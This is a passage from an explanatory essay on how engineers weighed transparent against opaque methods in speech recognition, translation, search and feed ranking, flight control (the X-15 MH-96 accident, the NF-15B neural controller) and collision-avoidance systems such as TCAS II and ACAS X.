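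Google switched to a neural network in 2016, and this time it had people judge the results. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), bilingual raters scored translations of individual sentences from 0 to 6. From Chinese into English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The neural system thus closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. Google reported this as a 60% reduction in errors, although nobody had counted errors. The improvement was still real, and the raters had no reason to favour either design.

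In dropping the phrase tables, Google gave up the last part of the system that people could easily correct by hand.

### Sentences that nobody said

Neural systems also brought a new kind of mistake, in which the output could be fluent but have little to do with the source. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained phrase-based and neural systems on five kinds of German text and tested each on all five. Given "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), a phrase-based system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", and a neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls."

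Anyone can see that the first translation has failed, because two German words are still in it. The second is good English, so a reader who doesn't know German has no reason to doubt it. Neural systems didn't always make such fluent errors, though, and the one trained on legal texts translated the same sentence as "Sughum gravecorn".

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of these cases the invented text was harmful, for example describing violence or making false claims about people. Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

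IBM's recogniser rarely failed this way because every word it wrote had to correspond to some stretch of the recording. If it had proposed ten words for a silence, P(A|W) would have been tiny, and the sentence would have scored lower than a candidate with no words. Its typical mistake was to write "bill" for "pill". Whisper generates text piece by piece, as a chatbot does, using both the recording and the words it has already written. During a pause, the recording provides little information, but Whisper can still continue the text from its earlier words.

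These invented sentences came from letting a neural network write freely, not from opacity alone. The recognisers that Huang and colleagues describe from the early 2010s were also opaque. They used a neural network to identify the sounds, but a hidden Markov model still tied each word to part of the recording. Opacity did make the problem harder to fix, since Whisper has no table in which an engineer could find an invented sentence and lower its probability.

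Invented sentences barely change the usual score. Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings of 20 words each, and ten of the transcripts each contain ten invented words. That adds 100 errors to 20,000 spoken words, or half a percentage point. A new model that invents these sentences but cuts ordinary mistakes from 6% to 5% would still score better than the old one. In mid-2025 the best model on Hugging Face's public ranking for English had an average error rate of about 5.6%, which doesn't separate invented sentences from misheard words.

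Some users can't check the transcript against the audio. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that the company Nabla had built a tool on Whisper to write up medical consultations, and that the tool deleted the original recordings. A doctor who suspected an invented sentence could check it only against her memory.

No regulator seems to have objected when engineers replaced written rules with statistics, or statistics with neural networks. In 2024 the US health department required hospitals to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of a critical text. That rule applies equally to transparent and opaque systems, so it didn't reverse the move to opaque methods.

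### Which account fits better

For speech recognition, the evidence favours the engineers. They chose statistical methods long before the shared tests began, they gave grammar-based methods a fair test, and customers bought the resulting products. IBM's commercial motives and DARPA's money affected how fast the change happened, but no system based on written rules seems to have done better at general dictation.

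The historians have a stronger case in translation. When researchers moved to statistics in the early 1990s, the best-known rule-based system conveyed more of the meaning, and the score they later adopted was biased against such systems. Google's human ratings in 2016 largely settled the question of quality for ordinary sentences. By then, few people had worked seriously on rule-based translation for twenty years, so nobody knows how good it could have become with the same money and computing power.

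## Search engines and social feeds: engineers who delayed the change

Google replaced the written rules in its translation service in 2007. Its search engineers had at least as much data to learn from, but they kept building their ranking formula largely by hand until 2015.

In October 2023, Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, testified for the company in the US government's antitrust case and explained why its engineers had delayed the change. He described a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand in detail how their system works (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). When things went wrong, "which they reliably did", the engineers wanted to find the cause and fix it.

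### Fixing a search for "French Revolution"

For a typical search, Google retrieves tens of thousands of pages, narrows them to several hundred with quick scoring, and ranks those with its best formulas. The formulas combine *signals*, numbers that each measure one thing about a page or how well it matches the search. Nayak's examples included the words on the page, the links to it, its age and the searcher's location.

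In 2007, people who searched for "French Revolution" got too many pages about that year's French presidential election, in which candidates had promised various revolutions. With four signals and invented numbers, the fault might have looked like this:

| Signal | Weight | History page | Election page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains both words | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Contains the exact phrase | 1 | 10 | 0 |
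| Links from other pages | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Freshness | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total score** | | **55** | **62** |

The totals come from multiplying each signal by its weight and adding the results. An engineer can see that freshness puts the election page 18 points ahead. Halving the weight of freshness would fix this search but worsen results for people looking for last night's football score. The phrase signal already separates the two pages correctly but has too little weight. Raising its weight from 1 to 3 takes the history page to 75 and leaves the election page at 62. Google made a similar repair, according to *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (glinden, 2007), which quotes a *New York Times* report.

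Google's engineers have a real version of this table. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Nayak opening an internal window that shows each result's total score and its score on every main signal.

The engineers required themselves to fix the algorithm rather than simply move the history page to the top. Udi Manber, then in charge of search quality, said in 2008 that they had to find the algorithm's weakness and a general solution to it, according to The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009). They then had to check that the solution didn't spoil other searches. By 2007 the formula had many thousands of interlocking equations, so nobody could check this just by reading it. Nayak described running a proposed change on a set of perhaps 15,000 searches and comparing scores from human raters.

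### Learning from clicks

When a search engine learns its ranking from clicks, it can correct a fault that no engineer has noticed. An algorithm takes records of past searches, including which pages people saw and which they clicked, and adjusts a model until it predicts the clicks well. If enough people skip the election pages, the model learns to put the history page first. But if the model is a neural network and keeps getting the search wrong, the engineer has no phrase weight to raise. The engineer can add examples and retrain it, then test what else has changed.

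Clicks can also be misleading, because people tend to click higher results more often. An early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often they saw it, and Nayak illustrated its weakness with a search for "currency conversion". Suppose 1,000 people see two converters, and 400 click the first and 200 the second. If the top position usually gets 500 clicks and the next one 150, the first converter got 80% of the clicks expected for its position and the second got 133%. The second is probably better, but a ranking based on raw clicks would keep it below the first, which would keep getting more clicks. A Google engineer corrected the signal to account for position.

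Google's hand-built formula also used clicks. One of its main signals, Navboost, is a table that records how often people clicked each page for each search in the past 13 months. Engineers can look up an entry, as they could in the phrase tables of the old translation system. For most other signals, engineers fit a curve to data and can then read and adjust it. These signals are partly learned but still transparent.

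### A learned model that Google did not use

By 2008 Google had a learned alternative. According to *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008), Peter Norvig, the company's research director, told the investor Anand Rajaraman that its best learned model did as well as the hand-tuned formula on Google's own measures, and sometimes better. Norvig said the engineers hadn't switched because they believed they could still beat the model, which he called hubris, and because they worried that it might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike those in its training data.

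The second reason is stronger, because many searches are rare or new, and an average score can hide a few terrible results. A year later, in a paper he co-wrote, Norvig urged language researchers to "embrace complexity", so the search team's caution didn't come from a general suspicion at Google of learned models.

Nayak's testimony calls for some caution, because Google had an interest in showing that its good results came from engineering and not mainly from click data that its competitors lacked. But earlier statements support him. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017) reports that Gary Illyes of Google did not expect machine learning to take over ranking, because it was too hard to debug.

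### RankBrain and its successors

In 2015 Google introduced RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a search. It represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, so it can apply what it has learned about one search to another that uses a synonym. This helps with rare searches, for which Google has few clicks. Nayak testified that no other launch he could remember had improved search quality as much.

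Waiting therefore delayed progress, though probably not by ten years. Google's large-scale work on neural networks began only in 2011, and the technique for turning words into useful vectors dates from 2013.

Google's search chief, Amit Singhal, left in early 2016, and the head of machine learning took over. MarTech's *What’s Next, As Google’s Head Of Search Leaves* raised the possibility that humans would stop shaping search results. RankBrain was already running before the change of chief, so the new appointment can't explain the original decision to use it. A later network, DeepRank, produced the biggest improvement since RankBrain. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions, but DeepRank found one about whether a friend or relative could collect the medicine.

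When Judge Amit Mehta asked how these models fitted together, Nayak answered that Google had not turned ranking over to them. Its engineers still maintained a ranking function they understood, and the networks' outputs went into it as extra signals. In the table above, RankBrain would be a fifth row. An engineer could see that RankBrain had given the election page 12 points and could reduce the signal's weight, but could not see why the score was 12. Nayak claimed only "a modicum of control", which seems accurate.

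The government's lawyer then showed him an internal presentation from 2019, the year before the lawsuit. According to the presentation, Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, because deep learning was "still a black box". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) also records that Google used RankBrain on only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds took too much computing power. Both caution and these computing demands helped to preserve the hand-built system.

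Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, said in February 2025 that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank was still hand-crafted, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Google was also trying to break DeepRank's output into components that engineers could understand. Kim was not under oath, Google's lawyers were on the call, and Google was then arguing about how much data it should have to share with competitors. Less than three weeks earlier, Nayak had said that Google was rethinking search from the ground up, with language models in a larger role, so the hand-built ranking may not last.

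The court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and ordered remedies in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* (2025), the 2025 ruling cites testimony that most of Google's measure of page quality comes from the page itself, not from links. But the case was mainly about the payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Neither ruling required Google to keep or abandon its hand-built signals.

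### Competitors that switched earlier

Microsoft's search engine began using a neural network called RankNet in 2005, and the Russian company Yandex introduced a learned ranking called MatrixNet in 2009. Kim, who was describing a competitor's system from outside, thought that Microsoft's complex learned functions were hard to repair and that this gave Google a big advantage over Bing.

Nayak testified that at various times over 19 years, Google's raters had put Google three or four points ahead of Bing on Google's own quality score. This suggests that adopting learned ranking early was not enough for Microsoft to catch up. It doesn't show that hand-built ranking was better, because Google also had far more users and therefore more data about rare searches.

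### X's "no hand-engineered features"

In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed and claimed, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers have designed, such as a measure of an author's popularity. X now relied on a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, to learn which posts were relevant to each user from their history of likes, replies and other actions.

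X's engineers wanted fewer parts to maintain, and the company said the change greatly reduced the complexity of its data pipelines and of the infrastructure that delivers the feed. It did not cite accuracy. Google's engineers had instead wanted a system whose ranking they could repair.

The claim is narrower than it sounds. The network predicts the probability that a user will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on, and a separate formula combines the predictions:

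final score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

People still chose the weights. X published the working values in August 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the code with AI, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and a penalty of 234 for a report. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, notes that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Suppose the network makes these predictions for two posts:

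| | Like | Reply | Report | Score | Score if the report penalty were halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.077 | 0.088 |
| A provocation | 4% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.053 | 0.112 |

The joke's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.077, so it ranks first. Halving the penalty for reports would put the provocation first without changing the network's predictions. An engineer can read and change these weights, but can't see why the network predicts that 3% of people like this user will reply to the provocation.

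Other hand-set rules apply after the sum. The formula multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, and the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user back. So X still uses hand-built rules to rank posts, even though it has removed hand-built inputs from its model.

Publishing code reduces secrecy, but it doesn't make a neural network understandable. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January code "redacted" and worried that people would think they could use it to audit the feed. The August release added the weights and the filtering code, which addressed part of his complaint.

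### What the feed was asked to do

The best evidence of harm from X's feed predates the Grok-based model. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 users, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political opinions more conservative, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). The effect lasted after people went back to a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts than the chronological feed, and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

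The algorithm's objective is a more likely cause of the shift than its opacity. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that the code Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. A readable model that predicted replies equally well would probably have favoured many of the same posts. But the experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't show which part caused the shift. Opacity mattered more in making the effect hard to discover, since researchers had to experiment on users to find it.

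Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether a result helped. Transparent signals had similar problems. Advertisers built *content farms*, huge sites of nearly worthless articles, partly to exploit the way Google counted links. Some paid students 50 cents an article. Engineers understood the link signal, but they still needed new signals to measure quality.

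### The European Union's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts.

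The second duty has been enforced more directly than the first. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to preserve their choice. Until then, the apps had returned to the profiled feed when users closed them. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, against X for its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers. The fine did not concern X's ranking. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommender, including the switch to the Grok-based model.

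These rules let Meta and X keep their learned models as the default, and the duty to explain main parameters does not require a model whose steps anyone can follow. The rule on profiling concerns which data a ranking uses, not whether people can understand the method. A neural network could satisfy it by ranking posts identically for everyone, but even a five-line formula would fail if it used a person's past clicks. Users can get a transparent method by choosing a chronological feed, but the law leaves that choice to them.

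## Aircraft and industrial control: what failed and what was certified

Aviation engineers need to find most faults in a flight controller before take-off because a pilot may have only seconds to deal with one, whereas Google's search engineers could repair a bad ranking after people noticed it. Aviation engineers are therefore wary of controllers whose behaviour they can't predict, although they have experimented with several since the 1950s.

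### Fixed, scheduled and self-adjusting gains

A *feedback controller* measures how far a machine is from where it should be and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose a tank of water should be at 60°C, and the controller applies 2% of the heater's power for each degree of error. At 50°C it applies 20%. If the tank needs about 10% power to stay warm, the temperature will settle at 55°C, where the remaining error produces exactly that 10%. Engineers therefore add a second term that grows for as long as the error lasts, and often a third that responds to how fast the error is changing:

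power = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

Engineers call this a *PID controller*, for proportional, integral and derivative. They tune it by choosing the three multipliers, or *gains*, often by trial and error on the machine itself. Anyone who knows the gains and the recent errors can calculate what the controller will do next.

Aircraft are harder to control because moving the tail has much more effect in dense air than in thin air. Suppose the nose is 4° too high. At high altitude, a gain of 0.5 might remove half the error with each correction, leaving 2° and then 1°. Lower down, where the tail is five times as effective, the same gain removes two and a half times the error. The nose swings from 4° too high to 6° too low, then to 9° too high, and the swings keep growing. A gain of 0.1 would work well there but correct errors slowly at high altitude.

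The usual solution is *gain scheduling*. Engineers work out a suitable gain for each flight condition in advance and store the gains in a table, which the controller uses as speed and altitude change. Engineers can read the table and test every row, but they need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics well enough to fill it in.

In *adaptive control*, the controller adjusts its own gains during flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when designers of high-performance aircraft wanted autopilots that could cope with a wide range of conditions. An early version, the MIT rule, changes a gain θ at this rate:

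dθ/dt = −k × e × (∂e/∂θ)

Here e is the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one, ∂e/∂θ is how much e would change if the gain θ rose slightly, and k sets the speed of learning. If e is 2 and ∂e/∂θ is −0.5, raising the gain would reduce the error, so the rule raises it at a rate of k. Researchers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the gain.

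### The third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber dropped it at 45,000 feet, and the rocket plane's engine could then take it out of the atmosphere. The first two X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

The MH-96 raised its gain until the tail mechanism began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it enough to keep the oscillation small. A filter picked out movement at the frequency where the mechanism tended to oscillate, a circuit compared the size of that movement with a fixed reference, and small motors adjusted the gain. As the aircraft descended into denser air, the oscillation was supposed to grow and bring the gain down. The designers therefore didn't need a table of gains or accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics.

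This left a very thin safety margin. In the example above, the high-altitude gain of 0.5 could rise to nearly 2 before the swings stopped dying out, and the MH-96 kept its gain as close to that limit as it could. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* lists turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements as other influences on the gain, because all of them could contain the frequency that the filter let through.

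The Air Force chose the X-15 because its huge range of speeds and altitudes would severely test adaptive control. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 adaptive system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights, and that the pilots detected only one of them. Pilots rated it better than fixed gains outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, but about the same elsewhere. One pilot wrote that it "unburdened the pilot" and left him time for sightseeing.

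Other pilots trusted the system less. Thompson and Welsh report that some felt it was flying the aircraft and that others came to like it until it "bit" them. On its fourth test flight, in 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down during re-entry while an automatic mode was holding it up, and he flew well off course. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) links his loss of control to this conflict between the pilot and the controller.

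### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts rocking the wings for another experiment. They tilt too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
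| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The X-15 comes out of the spin in a steep dive, upside down |
| 10:34:37 | The tail begins to swing rapidly back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 contributed to the accident in two ways. Above the atmosphere, where the tail is useless, the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters. The MH-96 turned these on when its average gain rose above 90% of the maximum and off when it fell below 60%, because a high gain normally meant thin air. The electrical noise kept pushing the gain down, so the thrusters were off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no light indicated this. By bad luck, they had come back on just before each manoeuvre he was due to perform, so the aircraft seemed to respond normally.

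Adams eventually took over the thrusters by hand. But he had switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode for the experiments, and probably read it as if it were in normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further off course, until the X-15 was flying sideways. As the air thickened, the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

During the spin, large movements and commands masked the small oscillation that should have lowered the gains, so every gain rose to its maximum. The X-15 then entered dense air with gains suited to almost no air. The tail surfaces swung through 20° as fast as their motors could move them, which also stopped the MH-96 from reducing the gains. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The aircraft broke apart at about 60,000 feet, killing him.

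### How far the controller was to blame

The accident board reported after two months. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 adaptive controller had then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations were a heading display for the ground controllers and a medical test of pilots' susceptibility to vertigo, neither of which concerned the MH-96.

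Thompson and Welsh, who worked at NASA's flight research centre, criticised the design more strongly. They accepted that the loss could not be "attributed solely to the adaptive concept", and that separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster motors, would have prevented this particular failure. But the controller was supposed to handle such practical limitations. It had worked exactly as its designers intended, but they had not considered this combination of events.

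Nearly fifty years later, NASA reviewed the accident because companies were planning spacecraft with similar flight paths. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The review spread the blame more widely than the board had. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in it, found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. They thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had ended the mission when they saw signs of malfunction. Instead, a controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin. Managers had also never required a high-altitude test of the experiment's motor.

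The review still found that oscillations induced by the MH-96 had destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations, but he seems to have forgotten.

The MH-96 was therefore the direct cause of the break-up and a partial cause of the spin. The controller was opaque mainly to Adams, who had no indication that it had turned off his thrusters or raised the gains to the maximum. It was not opaque to engineers in the way a neural network is. NASA (2015) reports that the reviewers explained the oscillation with describing function analysis, a mathematical technique from the early twentieth century. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

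In their 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one side of the tail. Their model of the MH-96 lost control, while their own controller recovered and completed the flight. They concluded that modern controllers would have made all of the program's roughly 200 flights safe.

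This claim is too strong. The simulated fault was not the one NASA's engineers described, in which noise lowered the gains and shut off the thrusters. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. It does show that a controller designed with explicit limits on how far the tail can move would handle a fault that the MH-96 could not.

### Neural networks on an F-15

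Thompson and Welsh had questioned whether ordinary aircraft needed adaptive control at all. Fixed gains had given the other X-15s satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and engineers could schedule several gains if one was not enough. Scheduled gains became the normal choice for high-performance aircraft without a regulator having to impose them, because they gave engineers most of the benefit of adaptive control with fewer surprises.

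In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers replaced the MIT rule with designs that came with proofs of stability. The proofs show that the controller's adjustments can never increase a quantity that behaves like stored energy, so the errors can't grow without limit. But in 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that small disturbances, or vibrations missing from the model, could still make these controllers unstable. Researchers spent much of the 1980s making the designs more robust.

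NASA returned to flight tests with Boeing in 1999, this time with neural networks on a modified F-15. The networks were meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. In the first, networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. In the second, from 2003, they updated these estimates in flight, but the flight controls never fully used the results.

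In the second phase, a network changed the control commands directly. If the pilot asked for a roll of 20° per second and the aircraft reached only 12°, the network would adjust its weights to increase the command until the gap closed. According to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, it did this "without regard to knowing the cause of the error". This is useful because nobody can write a table for every kind of damage, but it is also a weakness because the right response to a jammed tail may be wrong for a faulty sensor.

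Test flights began in 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes tests in which one side of the aircraft's horizontal tail was frozen in flight to imitate a failure. Emami and colleagues report mixed results. The network clearly improved pitch control when the engineers simulated structural damage. With a failed control surface, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot helped to cause. In such oscillations, the pilot and the controller may both correct the same error and together overshoot.

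The engineers changed the network's inputs, made its weights shrink back over time and stopped it learning from very small errors. These changes helped considerably. NASA retired the aircraft in January 2009, and the agency's next project looked for simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify properly, because the F-15's controller had behaved unpredictably under unexpected faults.

The network's opacity can't be the whole explanation for this, since the MH-96 had only one adjustable gain for each axis and still surprised its designers. Both controllers changed themselves in flight. A controller that learns quickly also has high gain, and may push the control surfaces to their limits or set off vibrations that its designers left out of the model.

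Controllers that adapt in flight are hard to certify. Engineers normally show regulators how far a controller's gain could rise before the aircraft became unstable, but this margin keeps changing if the controller adjusts its own gain. Civil software standards also expect developers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement and test it. A neural network's individual weights don't correspond to written requirements, and if the network learns in flight, the developers' tests no longer cover its current behavior.

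Unmanned aircraft give researchers more freedom. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes tests of a small remotely piloted aircraft whose controller learned a model of the aircraft during flight. When the researchers deliberately reduced the aircraft's roll stability, it rocked at first, then settled as the model improved. A pilot on the ground could also fly it in this state, but found it difficult.

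NASA later adopted a more modest form of adaptation for its Space Launch System, a rocket for carrying astronauts. A fixed-gain controller does most of the steering. The adaptive part raises the overall gain when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it when an unwanted vibration appears. NASA tested this on an F/A-18 fighter in 2013, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's. The engineers wanted an algorithm simple enough that they could predict its behaviour and analyse it with the traditional stability margins.

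### TCAS II's written rules

Airliners also carry TCAS II, an automatic system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The United States required it on large airliners from 1993. It sends queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will pass. If two aircraft are on course to come too close, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Engineers wrote the collision-avoidance system's logic by hand. Its basic test divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the threshold for advising a climb or descent is 25 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots cover a nautical mile every six seconds, so they reach the threshold at just over four miles. Many more rules decide which way to send each aircraft and when to strengthen or reverse the advice. As with XCON, the expert system that configured computers,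 changing one rule could affect others.

A reader could follow any of these rules, but they still contained a serious flaw. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS II advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The rules could reverse the advice when a crew did the opposite of what TCAS II advised, but they did not do so when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height.

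The controller's instruction and the crew's decision to follow it helped cause the collision, as did the written logic. Version 7.1 of TCAS II corrected the rule for reversals. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "Level off, level off". European airlines had until December 2015 to install the new version, more than 13 years after the collision. Engineers could read the faulty rule, but agreeing on a correction, testing it and installing it across a fleet took most of that time.

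### Computing the advice instead

In the late 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began paying for a replacement called ACAS X. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described how aircraft move, assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and had a computer calculate the advice that minimized the penalties for every situation in a large table. This replaced the earlier method of writing rules for individual situations.

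The method is *dynamic programming*, which starts at the end and works backwards. Suppose two aircraft will pass in 20 seconds, and the system can alert the pilot now, 10 seconds from now, both times or never. A collision costs 1,000 and each alert costs 30. The chances of the aircraft being at the same height ten seconds later are:

- 30% if they are at the same height now and the system stays silent
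- 10% if they are at the same height now and it alerts
- 2% if they are at different heights now and it stays silent
- 1% if they are at different heights now and it alerts.

If they are at the same height when they pass, they collide. The computer first fills in the rows for 10 seconds, then uses the cheaper cost in each of them to calculate the rows for 20 seconds:

| Time left | Heights | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an alert | Advice |
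|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Same | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 30 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 130 | Alert |
| 10 s | Different | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 30 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 40 | Silence |
| 20 s | Same | 0.3 × 130 + 0.7 × 20 = 53 | 30 + 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 20 = 61 | Silence |
| 20 s | Different | 0.02 × 130 + 0.98 × 20 = 22.2 | 30 + 0.01 × 130 + 0.99 × 20 = 51.1 | Silence |

With 20 seconds left, waiting has the lower expected penalty even for two aircraft at the same height, because most such situations resolve themselves and there is still time for an alert. If the penalty for a collision were 10,000 instead, the third row would have 400 for silence and 250 for an alert, and the system would alert at once.

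The real tables cover relative height, both aircraft's rates of climb, the time left and the advice already given. The computer calculates them from assumptions that engineers wrote down rather than fitting them to flight records, so they are not a learned model. Lincoln Laboratory did use radar recordings to build realistic encounters for testing. In simulations of these encounters, ACAS X produced fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS II, though the size of the improvement depended on the version and the type of traffic.

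Engineers can look up any entry in the ACAS X tables, but nobody can read millions of entries and see the policy in them. In that respect the tables are less transparent than the TCAS II rules they replace. They are more transparent about the trade-off between collisions and false alarms, which is implicit in TCAS II's thresholds. In ACAS X the trade-off is a number that engineers can find and change, although they must then recalculate the tables and test them again.

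### Checking the tables by proof

Simulation can miss a rare but dangerous entry, so the developers also used *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out when advice would keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

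Suppose another aircraft is in level flight 200 feet above and will pass in 20 seconds. The advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and the pilot takes five seconds to respond. If we ignore the time needed to reach that climb rate, the aircraft climbs for 15 seconds, gains 15 × 25 = 375 feet and passes 175 feet above the other one. If the other aircraft starts 300 feet above, the gap is only 75 feet, and the advice is unsafe.

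The researchers proved general versions of these conditions and compared them with the tables' advice. In 2015 they reported situations in which an early version of ACAS X gave advice that could lead to a near-collision, although different advice would have been safe. A simulation might never have reached these situations. Some of the unsafe advice may have resulted from the method itself, which minimises an average penalty and may accept a small risk to avoid many false alarms. The developers worked closely with the researchers and could use the counterexamples to improve later versions.

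The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published a joint standard for the airliner version in 2018, and the FAA then set out how manufacturers could get equipment approved. Manufacturers use the tables in the standard instead of calculating their own advice, and they have to show that their equipment looks up the right entries. This made approval much easier than it would be for a controller that learned in flight, because regulators could examine one fixed set of numbers before any airline used it.

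A version for drones came closer to using an opaque method, because researchers trained small neural networks to imitate its tables, reducing about two gigabytes to a few megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove some safety properties of these networks and to find inputs for which other properties failed. The work showed that people can sometimes prove facts about a network they can't read, though these networks had only 300 units each and proofs become much harder as networks grow.

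### Factories and a data centre

Industry has mostly kept its simple controllers. Lane Desborough and Randy Miller of Honeywell surveyed more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills in the early 2000s and found that 97% of the basic control loops used PID. Only about a third performed acceptably, and more than a third had their automatic control turned off. Evidently, people don't always tune a controller well even when they can read its three gains.

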